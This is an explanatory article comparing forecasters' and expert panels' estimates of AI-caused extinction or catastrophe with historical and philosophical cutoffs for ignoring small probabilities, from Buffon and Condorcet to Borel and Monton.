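# How the lowest published estimates of AI catastrophe compare with proposed cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities

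## What does it mean for an estimate to fall below a cutoff?

Some philosophers hold that when the probability of an outcome is small enough, a person should treat that probability as zero, no matter how bad the outcome would be. The probability at which they draw that line is a discounting cutoff. Forecasters, economists and AI researchers have published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or mass death. If one of these estimates is below a cutoff, someone who trusts both numbers has a reason to leave the risk out of their decisions entirely.

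In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its participants included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, as Hadshar reported in a post co-written with the institute. That is 3,800 times a cutoff of one in a million (0.0001%), so a person who ignores everything less likely than the cutoff would still have to consider this risk.

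In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen uses the name "Low Risks Argument" for the claim that existential risks are so improbable that we should ignore them. Kosonen does not accept this argument. It works only if the estimated probability of an existential catastrophe is below the cutoff for ignoring small probabilities.

### How a tiny probability can dominate a decision

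Most formal treatments of risk start from expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, calculate it by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Kosonen, in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, compares a charity that saves one life for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody. The second charity's expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so a person who maximises expected value gives to it, knowing that the money will probably achieve nothing.

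Many people can accept that. It becomes harder to accept as the probability shrinks and the number of lives grows in proportion. A 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also has an expected value of 10 lives. So does a 10^-26 chance (a decimal point, 25 zeros and a one) of saving 10^27 lives, and ranking by expected value puts even that gamble above the certain rescue.

Fanaticism is the view that this reasoning holds however small the probability. In Kosonen's definition, for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some greater good such that having that probability of the greater good is better than having the lesser good for certain. Beckstead and Thomas define a matching principle for losses, which is the one relevant to extinction. It holds that for any bad outcome and any probability above zero, there is some worse outcome such that having that probability of the worse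 outcome is worse than having the original one for certain. A person who follows this principle would accept 1,000 years of certain suffering to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of suffering for some much longer period.

The best-known illustration is *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. That number is far too large to write out; even the much smaller 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion levels high. The threat is absurd and very improbable. But naming a bigger number takes only a few more symbols, so the mugger can raise the stakes faster than the listener can lower the probability, and the expected loss from refusing far exceeds five dollars. Yudkowsky would not pay, but could not satisfactorily explain why.

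*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into an offer with specific numbers. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep a promise. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days in exchange for the money in his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days, minus the one day the money is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

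Arguments for reducing existential risk can look a lot like this. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that a future civilisation could support 10^52 lives. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth many times more than a billion lives. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger uses research of this kind to exploit a descendant of Pascal.

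But AI extinction resembles Pascal's mugging only if its probability really is tiny. Pascal's mugging combines very high stakes with very small probabilities, and people sometimes misapply the term to high stakes alone, according to the entry *Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good.

### What a cutoff changes

A discounting cutoff prevents the mugging. In the simplest version, as Kosonen describes it, a person first assumes that no outcome with a very small probability will happen, then maximises expected value over the remaining outcomes. With a cutoff of one in a million, Pascal treats his probability of 10^-16 as zero. The offer of 10^18 days then has an expected value of zero, and his wallet is still worth one day, so he keeps it. A larger offer would not change his decision, because its expected value would also be zero.

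Ignoring every probability below a cutoff is a crude method. A one-in-a-million chance that AI kills 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Raising the cutoff from just below one in a million to just above it reduces the number of those deaths that count from 8,000 to zero.

Beckstead and Thomas note that probability has no natural threshold between "high" and "low", and they illustrate the problem with a story about a devil at a deathbed. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. But after 50,000 trades, the chance of getting anything is below one in 10^21. With a cutoff of one in a million, the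 person stops after 13,808 trades, because the next ticket has a probability just under 10^-6 and so counts for nothing. This is an odd place to stop, since the person has already accepted the same terms 13,808 times and their chance of living is already down to about one in a million.

Philosophers call the use of such a cutoff Nicolausian discounting. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) starts from another difficulty with it, which is that in some lotteries every outcome has a small probability, yet none seems ignorable. In a draw with ten million tickets, for example, one ticket is certain to win, but each has a chance below one in a million. Similarly, if extinction from AI is divided into enough separate scenarios, each may fall below a cutoff even though their total probability is well above it, so a fair comparison has to use the probability of the whole outcome.

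Tarsney raises a different complication. People who work on existential risk face some non-trivial probability of catastrophe whatever they do, and their effort shifts it very slightly. Forecasts of AI extinction estimate the total probability, not the far smaller change that one person can make to it.

Kosonen also describes two ways to avoid fanaticism without a cutoff. On one view, there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. On the other, people ignore only what they know will not happen. Unlike a cutoff, neither view gives a fixed probability to compare with a forecast.

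### Measuring the distance

Ratios are better than differences for comparing probabilities this small. The estimate of 0.38% is 3,800 times the cutoff of 0.0001% and 380,000 times a cutoff a hundred times smaller. The difference between the estimate and the cutoff hardly changes, going from 0.3799 to 0.379999 percentage points.

The usual unit for ratios of this size is the order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten. Base-10 logarithms count these factors. The logarithm of a number, written log10, is the power of ten that equals it, so log10(1,000) is 3 and log10(0.001) is -3. The distance of an estimate from a cutoff is then:

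distance = log10(estimate) − log10(cutoff)

For the superforecasters' median, written as a decimal (0.38% = 0.0038), and a cutoff of one in a million:

log10(0.0038) − log10(10^-6) = −2.42 − (−6) = 3.58

The superforecasters' median estimate is 3.58 orders of magnitude above the cutoff of one in a million, so it would have to be 3,800 times lower to reach the cutoff. A negative distance means that an estimate is below the cutoff. For example, a forecast of one in 100 million has a distance of −2. Doubling an estimate adds only 0.30, so ordinary disagreements between forecasters barely change the result.

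Once an estimate is above a cutoff, the ordinary expected-value calculation applies whether the margin is half an order of magnitude or five, so the distance does not measure importance. An answer of exactly zero is below every possible cutoff, but the formula gives no finite distance for it because zero has no logarithm, so zeros need a separate count.

### Which outcome, and by what date

Published estimates of "AI risk" refer to several different events, and the choice of event can determine whether an estimate falls above or below a cutoff.

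Extinction is the narrowest definition of catastrophe. The XPT question covered human extinction or a fall in the world's population below 5,000. One team of forecasters pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted peoples may number about ten thousand. Several teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down such groups.

An AI catastrophe, as forecasters most often define it, requires far fewer deaths than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 report from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), defines it as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, counting only people alive at the start of that period. With 8 billion people alive, that is over 800 million deaths. The XPT superforecasters gave a catastrophe of this size by 2030 a probability of 0.01%, which is a hundred times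 both their estimate for extinction by the same year and a cutoff of one in a million.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or, in the words of the review *Extinction of the human species*, "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". A person's estimate of existential catastrophe should therefore never be lower than their estimate of extinction over the same period. No such rule holds for the 10% catastrophe, because either event can happen without the other. Humanity might lose a tenth of its population and recover, which would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, or it might permanently lose control of its future while almost nobody died.

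An estimate of "catastrophic" outcomes may include events far less severe than extinction. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Those outcomes could involve more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP also asked about a "major harm event", with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave that a 70% chance of happening by 2050. It would be a mistake to compare either figure with a cutoff as if it were an estimate of extinction.

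Dates matter just as much. A longer period gives an event more chances to happen, so an extinction estimate can't be compared with a cutoff unless it specifies a date. The XPT superforecasters' median for AI extinction was 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. The 2030 figure is exactly at a cutoff of one in a million, while the 2050 figure is 300 times the cutoff (2.48 orders of magnitude above it) and the 2100 figure is 3,800 times the cutoff (3.58 orders of magnitude).

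The day on which people answered also matters. XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Which estimates count as credible

A search for the lowest number has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone can supply one. It takes no work to write "one in a trillion", and that figure would fall below a cutoff of one in a million by six orders of magnitude. For the comparison to mean anything, an estimate has to meet four conditions:

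- It comes from an identifiable person or organisation, or from a panel whose organisers have documented who took part and how.
- It states the outcome, so that a reader can tell extinction from a 10% catastrophe or an existential one.
- It states the date by which the outcome would happen.
- Either the source has published the reasoning behind the number, or the forecaster has a record of predictions that others can check.

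Forecasters can meet the last condition in either of two ways. An economist who has never entered a forecasting contest can qualify by publishing an argument that readers can inspect. Superforecasters can qualify on their record, although Hadshar cautions that it consists mostly of short-range questions about geopolitics and economics and may not carry over to AI or to distant dates. An interview remark that the danger is "basically zero" fails several of the conditions, since it gives no date and often no definite outcome. An estimate must be definite enough to compare with a cutoff and open enough for someone else to criticise, but it doesn't have to be correct or even plausible.

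## What cutoffs have been proposed, and how small are they?

Proposed cutoffs range from about 5% down to 10^-50. Few of the people who chose them were thinking about extinction. The oldest cutoffs come from eighteenth-century France, where mathematicians wanted to know how much a gamble was worth and how sure a court had to be to convict someone.

### Nicolaus Bernoulli: no number

The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back to the St Petersburg game, which the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced. In a common version, described in Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, then pays the player $2^n, where n is the number of flips.

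The chance that the game lasts exactly n flips is 1/2^n, so each possible length adds (1/2^n) × $2^n = $1 to the expected value. The game has no maximum length, so the expected value is infinite. Someone who maximises expected money would pay any price to play, even though half of all games pay only $2 and one in 64 pays more than $100.

In 1714, Bernoulli suggested leaving out improbable cases, which "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (translated by the philosopher Bradley Monton and quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*). The remark doesn't include a figure for the cutoff.

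Almost any small cutoff gives the game a modest value. With a cutoff of one in a million, only the first 19 flips count, so the game is worth $19. With a cutoff a billion times smaller, 49 flips count and it is worth $49. The choice of cutoff matters much more for an estimate of extinction risk, because an estimate below the cutoff is ignored entirely.

### Buffon: 1 in 10,000

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, proposed a numerical cutoff for ignoring small probabilities in a 1777 essay. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated the essay into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*.

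Buffon argued that a sensible person can disregard a chance of about 1 in 10,000. He based this cutoff on the fear of death, because he thought nothing affects people more. From mortality tables, he calculated odds of 10,189 to 1 that a 56-year-old man will live more than a day. Buffon argued that a healthy man of that age, who has experience and mature judgement, doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours. If such a man can disregard that chance of death, he can disregard an equal chance of anything else.

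Buffon applied the rule to hopes as well as fears, in every kind of game, bet and danger. He imagined a lottery with one winning ticket and 10,000 losing tickets, and concluded that a man with one ticket has no reason to hope. For a man who insisted on buying a ticket every day, Buffon suggested a bet at even odds that he would die before he won.

Beyond this threshold, a person has what Buffon called moral certainty, which is enough to act on. He considered physical certainty, such as our confidence that the sun will rise tomorrow, far stronger. He assumed 6,000 years of sunrises, doubled the odds with each one, and put the odds of another at 2^2,189,999 to 1, a number with more than 659,000 digits. So even in his scheme, a 1 in 10,000 chance is far from impossible.

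Buffon described the method to Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, who approved of it but thought the number too high. In a 1762 letter, Bernoulli pointed out that people who are already ill do fear death. He argued that the method should therefore use the risk for healthy people, which is lower, and he preferred 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1, but he saw hardly any need to go to 100,000 and said the difference changed none of his main conclusions.

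One of those conclusions concerned the St Petersburg game. Buffon gave two main reasons for its low value: the enormous prizes are too improbable to count, and extra money is worth less to someone who already has plenty. He also had a child play the game 2,048 times, with prizes starting at one écu (a French coin), and the average payout was about five écus. His cutoff gives a similar value of 6.5 écus, because it leaves thirteen possible outcomes, each worth half an écu on average.

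Buffon also considered the objection that people sometimes do act as if sudden death were a real possibility. For example, someone who accepts a large deposit from a friend will write a note about it the same day. He replied that people do this out of honesty and for the friend's peace of mind, not because they are afraid of dying that night.

The historian Edward Gibbon raised a better objection in his memoirs. He agreed that people ignore the chance of dying today, but he put this down to thoughtlessness. He asked whether you would feel perfectly easy if your name were on one of 10,000 tickets in a public lottery that was about to choose someone for immediate death. The probability and outcome are the same as Buffon's, but the lottery forces people to think about the risk. If Gibbon is right, Buffon measured how people behave when they aren't thinking about a risk, whereas a cutoff is supposed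 to guide people who are.

### Condorcet: 1 in 144,768

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician and political reformer, asked how great a risk of false conviction a just society may impose on its citizens. Daston's *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (2007) cites a 1785 essay for his answer, which was that a citizen must have a probability of at least 144,767/144,768, or 0.999993, of escaping wrongful conviction. Modern writers cite the remaining risk, 1 in 144,768 or about 0.0007%, as Condorcet's cutoff.

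He had hoped to use a risk that anyone would take without hesitating, such as crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather, on a seaworthy boat with a competent crew. But nobody had reliable statistics for the crossing, so he turned to mortality tables and compared the risk of dying within a week at two neighbouring ages, such as 39 and 40. The difference between those risks gave him his fraction.

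Condorcet had already seen part of the problem that Gibbon raised. He insisted that the cutoff be based on a risk that people take voluntarily and knowingly, and excluded risks that people neglect because they are "habitual and inevitable". Buffon's daily chance of death is that kind of neglected risk. It is unclear whether anyone knowingly accepts the extra risk of being 40 instead of 39. Daston also notes that the method assumes people treat equal risks equally, which psychologists have found they do not. For example, many people are happier in a car than on an aeroplane.

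Condorcet's number had a narrower purpose than Buffon's. It was a limit on how much risk a state may take of harming an innocent person, not a general rule for ignoring anything less likely.

In *Mémoire sur le calcul des probabilités*, Condorcet observed that most solutions to the St Petersburg game capped the number of flips, either because the later chances were too small or because the banker would run out of money. For gambling, he preferred to treat expected value as an average rather than rely on a cutoff. An average is a good guide only for people who can play many times. If his version of the game stops after 14 flips, a player should pay 8 coins, which is the game's expected value. That player has a 7 in 8 chance of losing money and a 1 in 16,384 chance of winning 16,376 coins.

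Condorcet thought a reasonable person might refuse a favourable gamble if the stake was a large part of their fortune and the chance of winning was very small. He thought the same person might buy a lottery ticket at a bad price, because they wouldn't miss the money. Buffon's rule doesn't allow for this, because it makes the ticket worthless however little it costs.

### Borel: a different cutoff for each scale

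In the twentieth century, the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed that the size of a negligible probability depends on how much of the world is under consideration:

- On the human scale, a person can neglect probabilities of 10^-6 (one in a million) or less.
- On the terrestrial scale, which covers the whole Earth, the figure is 10^-15.
- On the cosmic scale, it is 10^-50.

Borel based his first cutoff on daily life, as Buffon had. He estimated that a Parisian had about a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a traffic accident each day, and that people would think a man mad if he stayed indoors to avoid it. But in a population of a billion, a one-in-a-million risk to each person will affect about a thousand people. For humanity as a whole, Borel therefore made the cutoff a billion times smaller, or 10^-15. He thought an event with a probability of 10^-50 would never happen, or at least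 that nobody would ever observe it.

It isn't clear which of these scales applies to human extinction. Someone deciding how to spend their own time or money might use the human scale, but extinction is an event on the scale of the whole Earth. The cutoffs for these two scales differ by a factor of a billion.

Borel's scale also belongs to a tradition that was mainly concerned with what to believe. *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (Shafer, 2024) traces Cournot's principle, the idea that highly probable events are practically certain, through nearly a thousand years of scholarship. The principle implies that very improbable events are practically impossible. But a person can be practically certain that their house won't burn down this year and still insure it. A discounting cutoff is a stronger rule, because anyone who follows it ignores possibilities below the cutoff however much they stand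 to lose.

The French government once ran a lottery that drew five numbers from 1 to 90. A player trying to name all five had one chance in 43,949,268, and according to Shafer, the government ignored the possibility that anyone would succeed.

Critics object that every draw produces some improbable result. The mathematician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer defends a modified version that applies only to predictions that are made in advance and simple to state. The lottery had more than five billion possible results if the order of the numbers is counted, and nobody can make that many separate predictions.

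### Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion

Monton (2019) gives the modern philosophical defence of cutoffs in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, and names the view Nicolausian discounting after Nicolaus Bernoulli. He proposes ignoring probabilities below a cutoff because, he argues, people who maximise expected utility in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Utility measures how good an outcome is for someone, so it need not rise in line with money.

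Monton's personal cutoff is usually given as 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10^-16, which is roughly the chance of flipping 51 heads in a row. It reflects how small a chance one person is prepared to ignore and is not based on mortality tables or accident rates. It is half of Borel's terrestrial figure.

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep his promise at 10^-16. With a cutoff of 5 × 10^-16, Pascal would ignore the promise and keep his wallet. He would hand over the money under Borel's cosmic cutoff of 10^-50, because the probability is well above it.

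Two people with the same cutoff can still disagree, because there are several ways to apply it, a number of which Kosonen compares. The simplest is naive discounting. Lexical discounting uses small probabilities only to break ties. Tail discounting orders outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end if their total probability is small enough. Under tail discounting, extinction could count even if its own probability was below the cutoff, because it would be grouped with every outcome at least as bad.

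### One in a million as a safe level

Other writers have instead used everyday behaviour to argue that some small probabilities are too large to ignore. In a 2022 post, *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis argues that people routinely take one-in-a-million risks seriously. They work to prevent air crashes, vote although a single ballot is very unlikely to decide an election, and support programmes to defend the Earth against asteroids. Lewis concludes that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as Pascal's mugging.

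Lewis describes a range of probabilities that are too large to ignore but leaves open what to do about smaller ones, so this isn't a cutoff. On Lewis's view, a risk of one in a billion might still deserve attention.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make a similar argument about road safety. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, and it doesn't seem fanatical to wear a helmet or a seatbelt. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* describes this argument and objects that these precautions require almost no sacrifice, so taking them doesn't show that people would make large sacrifices at the same odds.

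The same reply applies to Borel's Parisian. Staying indoors for life is an enormous sacrifice to avoid a one-in-a-million daily risk, so refusing to make it doesn't prove that the risk can be ignored. Borel and Lewis reach opposite conclusions about risks of the same size partly because the precautions in their examples require such different sacrifices.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* nevertheless defends Monton's general approach and gives a rough range for the cutoff. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that spending a billion dollars on AI safety could reduce existential risk by around 10^-5, even on quite conservative assumptions. The post treats this as implausibly high for a cutoff. If funding an independent researcher would reduce the risk by only 1 in 10^20, however, its author is comfortable treating that as zero and giving the money to a near-term charity. The cutoff could therefore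 fall anywhere between 10^-20 and 10^-5, a range of fifteen orders of magnitude.

### Five per cent for unsupported guesses

Another forum author proposes the highest cutoff, about 5%, for unsupported credences. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and an unsupported one has no good evidence behind it. On this view, someone should ignore a 3% chance of danger if it is only a hunch, but not if it was calculated from accident records.

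The proposed 5% cutoff is 500 times Buffon's figure, but it concerns numbers that may not measure anything. Buffon was asking whether a well-measured probability was large enough to matter.

### Thresholds that move

Some authors accept that people may ignore small probabilities but don't propose a single cutoff. The Russian mathematician Andrey Markov left the choice to the person applying the statistics, as a matter of moral responsibility. The philosopher Nicholas Smith gave a modern version of this position in 2014. He argues that no rule of rationality can demand infinite precision, so for every decision there must be some probability above zero that a person can safely ignore, though it may differ between decisions. Engineers similarly allow a larger error in a garden fence than in a jet engine.

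A threshold that depends on context is harder to refute with a single example, since its defender can always say that a different threshold applies in that case. But Cibinel argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, even one with a varying threshold, either produces fanatical verdicts of its own or leads someone to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers thresholds that vary with the act or with how a person divides up the possibilities. He concludes that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities does serious damage to rational decision-making.

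A range threshold is a less radical change that replaces the sharp cutoff with a range of probabilities. Probabilities above the range count in full and those below it do not, but there is no exact point within the range where the treatment changes. If the range ran from one in a billion to one in a million, for instance, an estimate of one in ten million would be a borderline case. Some defenders of range thresholds also use lexical discounting, which lets even the smallest probabilities break ties.

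Monton suggests softening the cutoff with a gradual discount. As a probability falls towards the cutoff, it counts for less, reaching zero weight at the cutoff itself. Probabilities just above and just below the cutoff then get almost the same treatment. The method still requires a specific probability at which the weight reaches zero.

A cutoff can also depend on the evidence. If a person's evidence can't distinguish a chance of one in 100 million from zero, they can round it down to zero. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, observed that there is usually no good theoretical reason to call a probability 10^-5 rather than 10^-10. He rejected the idea that it is an unforgivable error to assign zero probability to something extremely improbable. Such a cutoff would be low for coin flips, whose probabilities people can calculate exactly, and much higher for events that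 have never happened.

### The numbers in order of size

The table lists the cutoffs with a definite value, from highest to lowest. It leaves out Lewis's one in a million because risks at that level still count. None of the proposals lies between one in a million and 10^-15, a gap of nine orders of magnitude.

| Cutoff | log10 | Proposed by | Basis | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 (5%) | −1.30 | A forum author | Lack of supporting evidence | Unsupported credences |
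| 1 in 10,000 | −4.00 | Buffon | Chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | All hopes and fears |
| 1 in 100,000 | −5.00 | Daniel Bernoulli | Buffon's argument, limited to healthy people | All hopes and fears |
| 1 in 144,768 | −5.16 | Condorcet | Difference in weekly risk of death between two close ages | Risk of false conviction |
| 1 in 1 million | −6.00 | Borel, human scale | Daily risk of a fatal traffic accident in Paris | One person's conduct |
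| 1 in 10^15 | −15.00 | Borel, terrestrial scale | Human scale divided by a billion people | Events on Earth as a whole |
| 1 in 2 × 10^15 | −15.30 | Monton | Personal judgement | Decisions in general |
| 1 in 10^50 | −50.00 | Borel, cosmic scale | Too improbable for anyone ever to observe | Events in the universe as a whole |

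## What did superforecasters and expert panels estimate?

The most recent expert panel estimated a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The lowest group estimate is older and comes from the XPT superforecasters, who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, equal to Borel's cutoff for a single person.

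### The LEAP panel in 2026

The 2026 figures come from LEAP, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP because there was little systematic research on what these groups believe about AI. The experts in the first three waves included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Of the economists, 54 were professors, and 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

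In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe in two imagined worlds. In the slow-progress world, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress world, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table also includes the experts' overall estimates from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

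| Median expert's estimate of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The smallest estimate here, 0.08% (1 in 1,250), covers only four and a half years and assumes that AI improves slowly. If progress is rapid, the estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high, and the estimate for 2030 is more than twelve times as high.

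Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as much as a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to impose protective rules. That supports a low estimate only if the smaller disasters do come first and governments respond in time.

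The median expert on the panel also put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 10% by 2100. In the rapid-progress world, the median estimate was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow-progress world, AI's share was roughly 30%. Some of these experts thought that other threats were substantial too, so a small share for AI doesn't necessarily mean a small estimate of AI risk.

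The slow-progress figures may deserve less weight. In Wave 8, a month earlier, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. AI had nearly reached that level by 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, when METR, which tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

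### Economists and superforecasters on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for AI catastrophe, with no separate figures for economists or superforecasters. After the first three waves, the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. This is evidence against the idea that economists as a group find AI much less important than computer scientists do, but it predates Wave 9, so economists could still differ on catastrophe.

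The same early waves showed few differences between experts and superforecasters, though experts tended to expect more AI progress where the two groups disagreed. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected about as much progress as experts did, and more on some questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. In Wave 9, superforecasters gave a "major harm event" by 2050 a 70% chance, compared with 62% among experts.

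The institute now asks AI models similar questions. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. These forecasts were somewhat higher than the experts' overall estimates. For the next 12 months, the median was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). In July, the institute found that an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, which is one reason to take these numbers seriously.

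### The XPT in 2022

The institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022. It counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants, though some posts about the tournament reverse those numbers. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other in writing.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they rewarded skills they could measure sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The institute was testing whether people with these skills also tend to make reliable long-range forecasts.

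These were the medians for AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In relative terms, the two groups disagreed most about the next few years. The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for extinction by 2100.

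One reason is that the superforecasters didn't expect very powerful AI to arrive soon. They gave a 1% chance that by 2030 Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

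But AGI timelines can't fully explain their 2030 figure. Suppose only AGI could cause extinction, and it had a 1% chance of existing by 2030. An extinction estimate of one in a million would then imply that AGI, if it arrived, had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone by the end of that year. Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, but the superforecasters clearly also thought extinction was very unlikely to follow AGI quickly.

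Superforecasters now expect AGI much sooner than those in the XPT did. In LEAP's Wave 8, the median superforecaster gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2047 if it arrives at all. That implies roughly a 40% chance by 2047, three times what the XPT superforecasters gave for AGI by 2070. Some of the increase may come from different definitions. LEAP's AGI has to outperform most professionals at non-physical work, while the XPT's had to replace human labour fully or transform the world as profoundly. Even so, the XPT's estimates for 2030 and 2050 rest partly on a view of AI progress that superforecasters no longer seem to hold.

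The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that these numbers seem very big. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

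### Who took part, and why few changed their minds

Selection may have raised the experts' estimates. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Experts also dropped out more often (51% compared with 19%). One commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that the experts who joined such an odd and demanding project, and then stayed, were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity.

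Other results favour the lower estimates only weakly. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, but understanding other participants is a different skill from knowing what AI will do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 shorter-range questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

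Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, and had little fear that events would soon embarrass them, than if they were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future. In support of this explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried the other participants were about AI in the long run.

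The format probably didn't help either. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback. By then they had forgotten the details and had to rely on their notes. They described their teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

A group median also doesn't show how far apart the individual answers were, and some of the XPT's answers were zero. Readers of the report noticed that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on total extinction risk was only twice the lower end. The interval measures how precisely the sample identifies the typical superforecaster's opinion, not how uncertain each forecaster was or how likely they were to be right.

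### The sceptics and the concerned in 2023

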